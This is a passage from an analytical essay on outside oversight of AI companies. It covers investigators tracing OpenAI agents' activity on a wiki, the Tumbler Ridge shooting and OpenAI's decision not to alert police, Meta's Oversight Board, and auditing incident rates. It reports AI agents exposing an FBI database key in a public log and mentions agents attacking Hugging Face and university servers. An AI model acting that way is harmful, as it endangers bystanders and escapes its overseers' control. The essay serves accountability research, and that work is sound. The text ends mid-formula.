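Outsiders may blame the wrong company. This risk was fairly small for DSE Wiki, where several kinds of evidence agreed, but it is greater for a site with only a few edits and no useful visitor log. OpenAI's acknowledgement does not remove the risk, because the company mentioned "several internet sites" without listing them. Since the report came out on September 4, pranksters have also been able to copy the agents' style, so investigators should give more weight to entries that a site's server dated before then.

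The researchers and Reuters declined to show OpenAI the report in advance, though doing so could have reduced the risk of error. A company can often correct a technical mistake, and it is usually fair to let it try, but it can also use the time to prepare its own version of events. The refusal seems to have done little harm to accuracy, as OpenAI acknowledged the central claim a day after publication.

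Such an investigation may also harm bystanders. Agents had stored more than 200 requests to an FBI crime database in a public log at Vanderbilt University, some of which contained a working access key. DeGraff did not test the key and reported it to the FBI and the university. The wiki researchers removed personal information from their copy of the data and left out ordinary users' edits. They also warned readers that the original site would publicly log their addresses, as it had done with OpenAI's employees. These precautions were sensible but depended on the investigators' own judgment, and a less careful volunteer could have published the key.

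The most serious limitation is that discovery depends on luck. The researchers found agents that put their developer's name in their usernames, on a site that kept nearly everything they wrote. Agents with ordinary usernames, on a site that deletes its logs, might never be noticed. The researchers also asked an OpenAI model for likely hiding places, which may have made the search better at finding OpenAI's agents than other developers' agents. The results therefore do not show that rival developers' agents behave better.

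This kind of inquiry is valuable because it needs nobody's permission. METR had far better evidence about the Hugging Face attack, but it had to work on OpenAI's terms. The wiki researchers chose their own question and published data that anyone could check. OpenAI had left the wiki out of a long technical report nine days earlier. The researchers got the company to acknowledge the activity, but they could not make it answer follow-up questions, including how many sites its agents had used.

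## Tumbler Ridge: reviewing a company's decision not to call the police

In February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's staff had discussed the user's violent conversations eight months earlier, and the company had decided not to tell the police. Police, a privacy regulator and a US court are now involved in the case, and all three have more power over OpenAI than the wiki researchers had.

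### What OpenAI knew and did

In June 2025 an automated system flagged the user's account for describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the authorities. It later said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

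On February 10, 2026, the user, who was 18, shot her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The next day, OpenAI officials met a representative of the provincial government to discuss opening a Canadian office. The province says the officials did not mention having any evidence about the shooting, but that OpenAI asked the day after the meeting how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports. The Journal made the ban public later that month.

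The shooter had also used a second account. OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it found this account only after she was named as the shooter, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). The magazine, which reviewed material from her chat history, reports that she repeatedly discussed firearms and mass shootings with ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026, and that the chatbot gave her practical help.

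Two important claims about the June decision are allegations that no court has tested. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The province alleges that the company's leadership rejected the review team's advice.

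### Four questions about one decision

A reviewer could ask whether OpenAI's threshold was reasonable, whether the company applied it correctly, whether the process was sound, and how OpenAI treated similar cases. These questions may well have different answers, and each requires different records.

OpenAI chose the threshold itself. Under Canadian privacy law, a private company "may" give personal information to the authorities if it believes there is a risk of significant harm, but it does not have to, according to Global News. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer quoted in the same article, defends the word "imminent", arguing that a lower threshold would stigmatise harmless people, but adds that too high a threshold would miss genuine threats. To judge OpenAI's threshold, a reviewer would need the policy, the reasons staff gave when they wrote it, and figures on how many accounts a different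 rule would have caught. Rival companies' policies would also help, as rivals' security controls helped the Cyber Safety Review Board to judge Microsoft.

One argument against requiring a threat to be imminent before a chatbot company refers it to the police is that the company is badly placed to judge imminence. The police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, but OpenAI could not see their records. A referral was the obvious way to combine those records with the chats, which the police could not see, and someone with both could have judged the danger better.

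Whether OpenAI applied its threshold correctly depends on the conversations that staff read in June 2025 and the exact wording of the policy at the time. CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) relays a claim by Mother Jones that OpenAI shut down an account because the user had asked about mass killings at a famous real mall. A real target makes a threat more credible, but it doesn't show that an attack is about to happen. The attack came eight months later at a different place. So the two employees could have been right that the threat was credible, and their managers right that it was not imminent. In that case the fault would lie in the policy, as it did in the invented hospital case.

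To assess the process, a reviewer would need internal messages, case records and interviews with the people who took part. The reviewer should find out who had the authority to decide, whether anyone with experience of assessing threats read the conversations, and whether an employee who disagreed could appeal to someone more senior. Bauer hopes to learn whether OpenAI documented its reasons. If a dozen people debated a possible mass shooting and nobody wrote down why they decided against a referral, the process was poor even if the decision was defensible. The reviewer should also examine what happened after the ban, since OpenAI failed to notice that a user it had removed for violent content was using another account.

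To compare similar cases, a reviewer would need a list of the accounts that OpenAI flagged for violence over some period, with the decision and the reasons for each. Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina told Global News that he wants to see data on people whom platforms have removed for threatening harm, and whether anyone followed up. Public reporting is a poor substitute, because reporters find cases when violence follows. They don't hear about the accounts that OpenAI left alone and that led to no violence, which are probably much more numerous. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, describes more than 6,600 messages that a Florida State University student sent to ChatGPT in the year before a shooting there in April 2025. He faces murder charges over the shooting and has pleaded not guilty. Florida's attorney general has opened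 a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the case, and OpenAI denies the allegations. A reviewer would want to know whether OpenAI's staff had learned of the case by June 2025, and whether it changed how they treated the next account.

### What a lower threshold would cost

Suppose a chatbot company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of them belong to people who will later attack someone. The company can choose among three rules for when to tell the police.

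| Invented rule | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Referrals per future attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible and imminent threat | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| Credible threat | 4,000 | 8 | 500 |
| Every banned account | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

Dropping the word "imminent" doubles the number of attackers the police hear about. But the company has to make 3,800 more referrals to find four more attackers, which is

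3,800 / 4 = 950

for each one. If the police can stop a quarter of the attackers they are told about, the lower threshold prevents one more attack a year.

Whether that is worth 3,800 referrals depends largely on what the police do with them. If an officer checks a name against existing records and usually takes no further action, most people would probably accept that many referrals to prevent a school shooting. If armed officers turn up at the home of every teenager who has written a violent story, the policy could do a lot of harm, especially to people who are already suicidal. The company would also lose some useful information if users learned to hide violent thoughts from the chatbot.

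The example also shows why one terrible case can't prove that anyone misapplied a rule. Under the strictest rule, six of the ten attackers go unreported even if the staff make no mistakes. A reviewer who starts from one of those six will see a frightening file and no call to the police, but not the thousands of other accounts that looked much the same. OpenAI has the real figures or could compile most of them, though it would also need to find out from the police what happened to the people it reported.

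### Judging June by what happened in February

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and it is hard to avoid even for people who know about it. Tumbler Ridge is a hard case because much of the evidence the public has seen dates from after the decision. For example, the conversations Mother Jones published in November, about a home-made gun part, began in September 2025. They are strong evidence of the weakness of ChatGPT's safeguards and of OpenAI's failure to spot the second account. They cannot count against a decision the company made in June, but anyone who has read them will find it difficult to set them aside when judging the June conversations.

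Reviewers could reduce the problem by rebuilding the file as staff saw it in June, disguising the details, and mixing it with fifty other accounts that OpenAI flagged around the same time. They would then ask experienced threat assessors which accounts they would refer. If most of the assessors picked this one and few of the others, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had made a mistake. If they picked thirty of the fifty-one, the threshold would deserve more attention. Some assessors might still recognise the case, because it is famous. Reviewers would also need the other fifty files, which only OpenAI can provide.

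Hindsight can also distort employees' memories. Those who argued for calling the police may now remember being more certain than they were, and those who argued against it have a strong reason to remember the evidence as weak. Messages written at the time are much more reliable than their memories.

Reviewers should also judge the decision separately from its consequences. The province says in its lawsuit that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". It could have, but the police already knew the household, and after a call in June they would have had eight months to act or lose interest. Whether a call would have worked matters a great deal for compensation but has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have made one.

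OpenAI's later changes are weak evidence that its old rules were unreasonable, for a similar reason. Ministers summoned the company to Ottawa in late February, and it then wrote to them offering "immediate steps" in response to the shooting. It ultimately agreed to work more closely with Canadian police and health agencies, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. A company may tighten its rules because the old ones were unreasonable, because it has learned something new, or because ministers are angry. US federal courts generally don't accept such changes as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. A reviewer would learn more by applying the new policy to all the accounts flagged in 2025 and counting how many more OpenAI would have reported to the police.

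### Who is examining the case

OpenAI has no permanent outside body to rule on such a decision, whereas Meta has an Oversight Board that rules on some of its decisions. Five sets of proceedings each address part of the matter.

| | Purpose | Route to OpenAI's records | Likely output | Position by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police investigation | To find out whether anyone committed a crime | Warrants and formal requests | Charges, or a decision not to lay any | Open when police last commented, in September |
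| Coroner's inquest | To establish the facts of the deaths and help prevent others | Summonses, and evidence from the police | Public evidence and recommendations | Expected after the police investigation |
| Privacy commissioner | To decide whether OpenAI used personal information appropriately | An order to produce documents | Findings on compliance with privacy law | OpenAI is challenging the order in court |
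| Lawsuits by victims, families and others | Compensation and accountability | Court-ordered disclosure, if the cases proceed | Judgment or settlement | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss them |
| Province's lawsuit | Accountability, and money to rebuild the community | The same as for the families | Judgment or settlement | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss it |

The police have probably had the easiest access. In September an RCMP spokesman said that all companies that had received requests had complied, though he did not name OpenAI. The Western Standard reported that by July the police had also reviewed more than 100 interview statements and worked with the FBI on data from online accounts, and that they had not ruled out charges. But police publish little while a case is open. A group of news organisations went to court for the search-warrant documents and got hundreds of heavily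 redacted pages (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026, *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation*). If the police lay no charges, most of what they learned from OpenAI could stay in their files.

The inquest should be far more open. British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has promised that the public will have access to all the evidence presented. He said the scope was "as wide as you want", according to another report in the Western Standard, and could extend to events years before the shooting. The inquest is the best place to ask whether calling the police would have helped, because it can examine the police visits and the shooter's mental health care together with OpenAI's decision. But inquest juries in British Columbia are not allowed to assign legal responsibility. A summons from the province also does not by itself bind an OpenAI employee in California,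 so the coroner may have to rely on what the police have collected or what OpenAI volunteers.

In March the coroner had no date for the inquest. David Eby, the premier at the time, later said the inquest would follow the police investigation and a public inquiry could come after that "if necessary", according to CTV News. A public inquiry might have the broadest mandate, but nobody has ordered one.

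### What the lawsuits can bring out

OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, face 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. Plaintiffs filed thirty of them in early September, after mediation failed. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from the talks (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on September 21. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that day that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). Mother Jones published parts of the chat history three days later.

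A review by lawsuit ends if the plaintiff drops the suit. Sharma's party has since lost a provincial election. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that in November she asked the incoming Conservative premier to confirm that the suit would continue.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In November, it argued in a second motion that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, because California law requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

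That reply is correct but doesn't rule out the comparison. The law expects therapists to act because they learn of a danger that others can't see and have the training to assess it. OpenAI's reviewers also learned of a possible danger that others couldn't see, and two of them allegedly judged it credible. But a therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while OpenAI's staff see short extracts from strangers' chats, so a similar duty could produce the flood of referrals in the invented example. The First Amendment argument seems a better answer to complaints about what ChatGPT told the shooter than to complaints that the staff kept silent.

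If the judge decides that OpenAI had no duty to warn, the claims that depend on such a duty will fail, and the court will never consider whether the June decision was sensible. If she lets those claims continue, the plaintiffs can use *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Discovery is currently the most promising way to obtain the employees' messages about the account. The plaintiffs say that nearly everyone who reviewed it worked in California, within easy reach of the court. But a settlement could end the case before the public sees any of those messages.

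The court has already overruled OpenAI on one kind of record, the shooter's chat logs, which run to thousands of messages. OpenAI wanted them to stay sealed, but on December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The company had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that in more than a month nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

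The judge allowed only the narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested, including of advice on making weapons. OpenAI had a right to redact in METR's case but not in this one, so it had to give the judge specific reasons for secrecy, and it failed to do so. The logs should help outsiders compare what the user wrote before the ban with what she wrote afterwards. They won't show what the employees said to each other or why the company made its decision.

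### The privacy commissioner's order

British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner oversees the province's privacy laws. In February the commissioner's office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and its applications' "specific interactions" with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

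The report does not give OpenAI's grounds, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. OIPC's *Newsroom*, the commissioner's list of announcements, has an October 27 entry on the challenge and nothing further on it up to November 25. The commissioner is still waiting about ten months after the first request.

OpenAI may be arguing that the province has no authority over a company in California. Canadian authorities have recently rejected similar arguments. In May, federal and provincial privacy regulators, including British Columbia's, found that they had jurisdiction to investigate how OpenAI trained its early models, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*. Ontario's Court of Appeal has also let Canadian news organisations sue OpenAI there for copyright infringement, accepting that they had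 a good arguable case that some of OpenAI's companies do business in the province, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026). Neither decision settles the matter, because courts can review a regulator's view of its own powers, and the Ontario case concerned a different law in a different province.

OpenAI could instead argue that the order is too broad. The commissioner's investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether this was appropriate, including whether the replies could influence behaviour. Rules on when to call the police are at best marginally related to that subject. So even if the commissioner wins in court and gets every document, the final report may contain little about the June decision.

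OpenAI has taken an awkward position on where the evidence should come from. In September it told the California court that the lawsuits belonged in British Columbia, partly because courts there could compel evidence more easily (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). By late October it was asking a court in British Columbia to review an order compelling evidence. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because in September OpenAI was referring to witnesses and records in the province. But the records that matter most for judging OpenAI are its own, and the province replied that the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

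OpenAI has cooperated more with the same regulator before. In the joint investigation of its early models, the company's lawyers made extensive written submissions and its employees gave interviews. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that the federal privacy commissioner said OpenAI had engaged in good faith. However, that investigation took three years, and British Columbia still considers the matter unresolved. OpenAI may be more guarded now because any document it gives the commissioner could help 41 sets of plaintiffs.

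The judge's order in California may soon give the commissioner the chat logs without help from the court in British Columbia, but the policies and practices would still be missing. If the commissioner wins the right to them, the office can enforce its order in court, but it has little experience of doing so. It first filed an order in court in 2025, because a health authority in the province had not complied, according to The Tyee (2025). The health authority's offices and staff were all in British Columbia. A court there can hold a foreign company in contempt, but it would have more trouble making employees in San Francisco hand over their files. Canada's federal privacy commissioner has said that technology companies are harder to investigate when they have no business office in the country. OpenAI was discussing such an office with the province on the day after the shooting.

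## Meta's Oversight Board as a model for ruling on AI companies' decisions

Meta's Oversight Board, a group of experts from around the world, can overrule the company on whether a post stays on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018 as it faced criticism over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and its role in the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The board selected its first cases in October 2020, according to its *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Two board members now want AI companies to set up a similar body. Such a body could have ruled on OpenAI's decision in the Tumbler Ridge case.

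### How the board works

Meta funds the board through a trust, which pays the members. It put in $130 million at the start and selected the six individual trustees, according to Lawfare. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), the trust may not withhold members' pay because of how they decide cases, which makes it hard for Meta to punish a member for one ruling. The charter also makes the trust irrevocable, but Meta commits money only a few years at a time, so it can still let the whole board run out of money. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In the spring of 2026 it considered ending its support, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, but in May it agreed to fund the board through 2028. Social Media Today puts the new money at $13 million, but CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*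 reports that the board did not disclose the amount.

Meta chose the first co-chairs, then chose the other original members with them. The board now finds its own new members. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), a committee interviews candidates, the members vote, and the managers of the board's legal entity make the appointment. Members may serve up to three terms of three years. Removing a member requires a two-thirds vote and a breach of the code of conduct, and an unpopular ruling doesn't count as a breach. The board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026).

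Once Meta has rejected an appeal, the person who posted the content or the person who reported it can appeal to the board. Meta can also refer cases. The board takes the few cases that seem most likely to guide later decisions and assigns each to a panel with at least one member from the region concerned. The other members see the panel's decision before publication, and a majority of them can send the case to a new panel.

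Kenji Yoshino, a New York University law professor who sits on the board, compares its work to judicial review in the podcast discussion *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). Members first ask whether Meta followed its own content rules, which they treat much as a court treats statutes. They then ask whether those rules are compatible with international human rights law.

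The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Yoshino says Meta has always complied, even when the board ordered it to take down a speech by Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, and board members feared he would ban Facebook in response. Everything else the board produces is advice. Meta must respond publicly to its recommendations but may reject them.

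*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that by the board's own count Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a figure of 74% of 317 recommendations, which includes those that Meta had implemented, was still working on, or described as work it already did. Social Media Today reports this as the share that Meta "ultimately implemented", which is too generous, because Meta may never finish the work in progress and the board can't take credit for things Meta was doing anyway.

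### What Meta left out about cross-check

The board's review of Meta's cross-check system is the best evidence of how an adjudicator fares when the company controls the files. Meta was taking action against posts about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes daily. Cross-check was supposed to prevent the most damaging ones. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post if it seemed to break a rule, but it left up the same post from someone on a cross-check list while other staff reviewed it again. A post could go through five reviews before Meta removed it.

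When Meta referred its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts to the board in early 2021, it did not mention cross-check. Meta described the system only after the board asked whether Trump's account had received different treatment. In its ruling that May, the board recommended that Meta explain cross-check to the public and publish the system's error rate alongside the rate for ordinary enforcement.

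Meta's description had left out a great deal. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that her disclosures showed the system covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have taken down. Some employees had described the exemptions as "not publicly defensible". In one case the footballer Neymar posted a video with intimate images of another person without consent, and people viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it.

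The board demanded an explanation, and Meta briefed it on September 22. The members concluded that Meta's team had "not been fully forthcoming". They found that it had sometimes failed to provide relevant information and at other times had provided incomplete information. Haugen said that Meta had lied to the board repeatedly. The board did not make that accusation, and it would have needed Meta's internal messages to prove it.

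Facebook then formally asked the board for advice on September 28, in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). The board needed the request because its charter lets it give an opinion on Meta's policies only as part of a case or when Meta asks for one. Meta would have had little reason to ask without Haugen's disclosures.

The board then sent Meta 74 questions. According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all, and took months to answer some. The missing material included the most important record, the list of users who received the special treatment. Meta said that handing over the list would violate its legal obligations on user privacy. The board had legal advice that Meta could have dealt with this problem and disclosed more.

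Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a list without names. The list included each account's type, country and language, and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a business partner. Even these details were missing for a quarter of the Instagram accounts. Meta had defended cross-check as protection for people such as journalists in war zones, but the board could not tell from this list whether journalists and dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the officials they criticised.

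Meta did provide some damaging figures. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, but about 12 days in the United States and about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts in this type of review. After questions from the board, Meta also admitted that it had removed Neymar's posts but left his account active, although the normal penalty was to disable the account. Meta later announced a deal for him to stream games on Facebook.

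These figures support the board's conclusion that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than human rights. They are more credible because Meta supplied them even though they reflect badly on it. But the board had no good way to check whether Meta had withheld more damaging information. The board also received no evidence that Meta tracked whether decisions under cross-check were more accurate than ordinary ones. It had asked for that comparison in May 2021 and was still asking when it published its opinion in December 2022.

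The opinion contained 32 recommendations. The board wanted Meta to hide the most harmful posts during the extra review, to put journalists and human rights defenders in a separate queue from business partners, and to stop protecting commercial partners who kept breaking the rules. It also asked Meta to publish the criteria for getting on a list and to mark the accounts of protected politicians and businesses. Another recommendation dealt with limits on appeals to the board. In mid-2022, users could not appeal to the board over about a third of the content in cross-check, so the system also partly shielded prominent users from the board.

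None of this was binding. The board hadn't asked Meta to abolish the lists, and Meta says it kept the list-based reviews and renamed them in April 2024.

METR could measure what was missing from OpenAI's transcripts by tracing a sample of the agents' messages. The Oversight Board had no such method, so it depended on guessing what to ask and on a former employee with documents. An AI board should therefore be able to search the company's records itself and hear from staff in confidence. It could also announce beforehand that it will assume any record the company withholds without good reason is unfavourable to the company. Courts sometimes assume this about evidence that a party has destroyed. The Oversight Board's public count of unanswered questions is worth copying too, since it takes little effort and lets readers see where evidence was missing.

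### What Yoshino and Lemos propose

Yoshino and Lemos made their proposal on July 7, 2026, in response to a post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for both legislation and self-governance by the industry. They agree that AI needs laws but think legislators are too slow to manage alone. They set three requirements for an oversight body:

- Its members must be independent of the company and come from many countries and cultures. They need the power to bind the company, money that it can't take back, and control over who joins them.
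- The body must apply standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. These could be the company's own public commitments or an outside source such as human rights law.
- The public must be able to see what the body decided, how it decided, and how the company responded.

They add some minimum conditions, including irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms for members, and removal only for cause. The Oversight Board's own funding isn't quite irrevocable, as Meta's wavering in the spring showed. Meta also appoints the trustees and must agree to any change to the charter.

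The larger gap is that neither the three requirements nor the minimum terms include a right to the company's records, a strange omission after cross-check. A board could meet all of them and still rule on whatever account of events the company chose to give it.

### How existing bodies at AI companies differ

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early member, according to The Decoder. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett suggests that an AI company's ethics board could oversee releases, review risk management, and receive reports from whistleblowers. An internal committee can be useful because it can examine a model before anyone outside the company knows about it, and it shouldn't have to negotiate for months to see a list. But OpenAI does not publish its committee's decisions, as a founding member of the Oversight Board complains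 in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether the committee has ever blocked something management wanted to do.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors to the company's board, and by July 2026 its appointees held a majority, according to Yoshino and Lemos. On paper this is far more power than the Oversight Board has, since a majority of directors can usually replace a chief executive. But the trust does not hear individual cases or publish reasoned rulings on them. Yoshino and Lemos also object that its governing agreement was not public, that trustees serve for only one year, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override the trust.

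The power to replace a company's leaders may also be too drastic to use often. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, the law professor Kate Klonick recalls that when OpenAI's directors fired Altman in 2023, the employees revolted, he came back, and the board changed. A body that can only rule that a particular decision was wrong has less power, but it can use it without starting a fight over who runs the company.

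### A sample docket for an AI company

Most decisions at an AI company are very different from deciding whether to take down a post. These three invented cases show what an AI board might have to rule on.

| Case | Standard | What the board could order | What it could not repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused police referral.** Staff ban a user who describes shooting classmates, but don't tell the police. The user later attacks a school. | The referral policy in force that day, then the rights to life and privacy | A fresh look at similar accounts that staff did not refer | The deaths |
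| **Release after a failed test.** A model gives 8 dangerous answers to 100 test questions, and the limit is 5. Staff run the test again, get 4, and release it. | The published safety policy as it stood before the first test | Withdrawal of the model, or tighter limits, until it passes a proper test | Harm already done, and any copies that people have downloaded |
| **Delayed disclosure.** Agents break into a university's servers. The company finds out within a week but tells the university after ten. | Any legal deadline, then the company's reporting policy, then what comparable companies do | A full account, and notice to every other victim | Logs that the university has since deleted |

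In the police case, the board can't usefully reverse the decision, but it can correct how staff read the policy. If staff took "imminent" to mean "within days" and the board disagrees, it could order them to reread last year's refused referrals using the correct meaning. The Oversight Board's charter has a weak version of this power. When Meta loses a case, it must consider applying the ruling to identical posts in a similar context, if feasible.

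The board should also hear from people the company reported to the police, for example over a violent short story. The Oversight Board accepts appeals from users who want a post restored as well as from those who want one removed. An AI board that heard only about attackers the company had failed to report would probably keep pushing it to report more people.

An AI board couldn't simply copy the Oversight Board's charter, which excludes cases where a ruling could lead to criminal liability or regulatory sanctions. That exclusion could keep the board from hearing the police case and perhaps the other two. If the board dropped the exclusion, victims' lawyers would want everything the company gave it. Congress was able to keep the NTSB's reports out of damages suits, but a private board has no such power, so the company's lawyers would have good reason to give the board as little as possible.

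The release case depends on whether the policy allowed a second test. Suppose the model's true rate of dangerous answers is 6%, just over the limit. A single test of 100 questions would still give 5 or fewer about 44% of the time. A company that runs three tests and keeps the best result would pass with a probability of

1 − 0.56³ ≈ 0.82.

A board that reviews AI companies' decisions would need to see every test that staff ran, including those they threw away. Facebook users know when their posts disappear, but the public has no way of knowing that a model failed a test before release. An employee would therefore have to bring such a case, or the board would need the power to start one itself.

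A binding order would do the most good in the disclosure case, because information is often still useful when it is released late. But a board would have difficulty finding a standard to apply. OpenAI had no published framework for such cases when it kept quiet about the German wiki, so a board would have had to judge its silence by legal duties or other companies' practice.

### Objections

The board issued 200 rulings in almost six years, a tiny number for a company that was acting on 100 million posts a day. Klonick thinks it is misguided to criticize the board for this, because many wrong removals are plain errors that Meta is willing to reverse. Yoshino says the board's recommendations have had more influence than its rulings, because they deal with how mistakes arise. For example, Meta began labelling manipulated media after the board took up a case about an altered video of President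 Biden.

If the Oversight Board does most of its good through advice, that good depends on Meta's willingness to follow the advice. A similar board for an AI company could review a larger share of model releases than Meta's board does of content decisions, since it could examine every major model the company puts out. It would still see only a handful of police referrals out of thousands.

A company can change the rules that its oversight board applies. In January 2025 Meta began dismantling its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on immigration and gender identity. The board rebuked Meta in April for acting "hastily", CNA reports, but had no power to reverse the changes. AI companies also revise their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic largely dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to Just Security. If a board had been set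 up in 2025 to enforce that pledge, it would have lost its most important rule.

Yoshino's answer is international human rights law, which no company can amend. This works fairly well for speech, because the law has a developed test under which restrictions must be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. It offers much less help in deciding how many dangerous answers are too many for a model to be released. For that, a board would need outside technical standards, or at least a rule that the company can't weaken its safety policy until the board has publicly commented on the change.

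Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, but an AI company can't undo a school shooting or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The founding member writing in Just Security agrees and argues that a body that only responds to harm is too slow for AI. To act earlier, the board would need the power to delay a release. Wrongly delaying a model for three months could cost a developer a great deal of money and deprive users of something valuable, whereas wrongly restoring a post costs Meta very little. Companies would resist the power to delay releases more than any other.

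Finally, a company may gain legitimacy from a board while conceding little. Yoshino worried about becoming a "heat shield" for Meta before he joined. He now says he has seen no evidence that the board slowed the EU's Digital Services Act or other regulation, and that even a "keyhole" view of Meta is more than other outsiders have. He is hardly neutral, and nobody knows which laws would have passed without the board. A better test is whether the board publishes things that the company would rather keep quiet. It did so in its cross-check opinion, although Haugen deserves much of the credit.

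So far the idea has not spread. Klonick says that several other platforms considered setting up boards but decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one. Yoshino found that rivals saw the Oversight Board as controlled by Meta and could read its opinions for free. No other company had publicly shown interest in working with the board by July 2026, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. In October, the board appealed directly to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Yoshino would now prefer several companies to share the cost from the start, with more than one board so that none becomes too powerful. He doubts they will do this before a disaster. He said so in August, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but he had a much larger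 disaster in mind.

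## Auditing patterns across incidents: METR's risk reports and outside testing

Meta's Oversight Board first asked for the error rate of the company's cross-check program in May 2021 and was still asking in December 2022. Finding that rate takes a pattern audit, because a ruling on a single post can't show how often errors occur. A pattern audit can also show what the failures have in common and whether the company's controls usually stop them.

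How often a failure happens affects what a company should fix. If an agent misuses a password in one run in a million, blocking that password may be enough, but if it does so in one run in fifty, the company probably needs to change how it trains its models. The transcript of a single incident could look the same in either case.

### The denominator problem

Comparing developers' safety fairly by the number of incidents they publish also requires knowing how many times each developer's agents ran and what share of incidents its monitoring catches. If Developer A found 40 incidents last year and Developer B found 10, B could be safer, or it could have run its agents less often or missed more incidents.

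| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | 40 | 10 |
| Agent runs | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of detecting an incident | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated incidents, including missed ones | 50 | 100 |
| Estimated incidents per million runs | 25 | 500 |

The last row comes from

incidents found / (runs × chance of detection),

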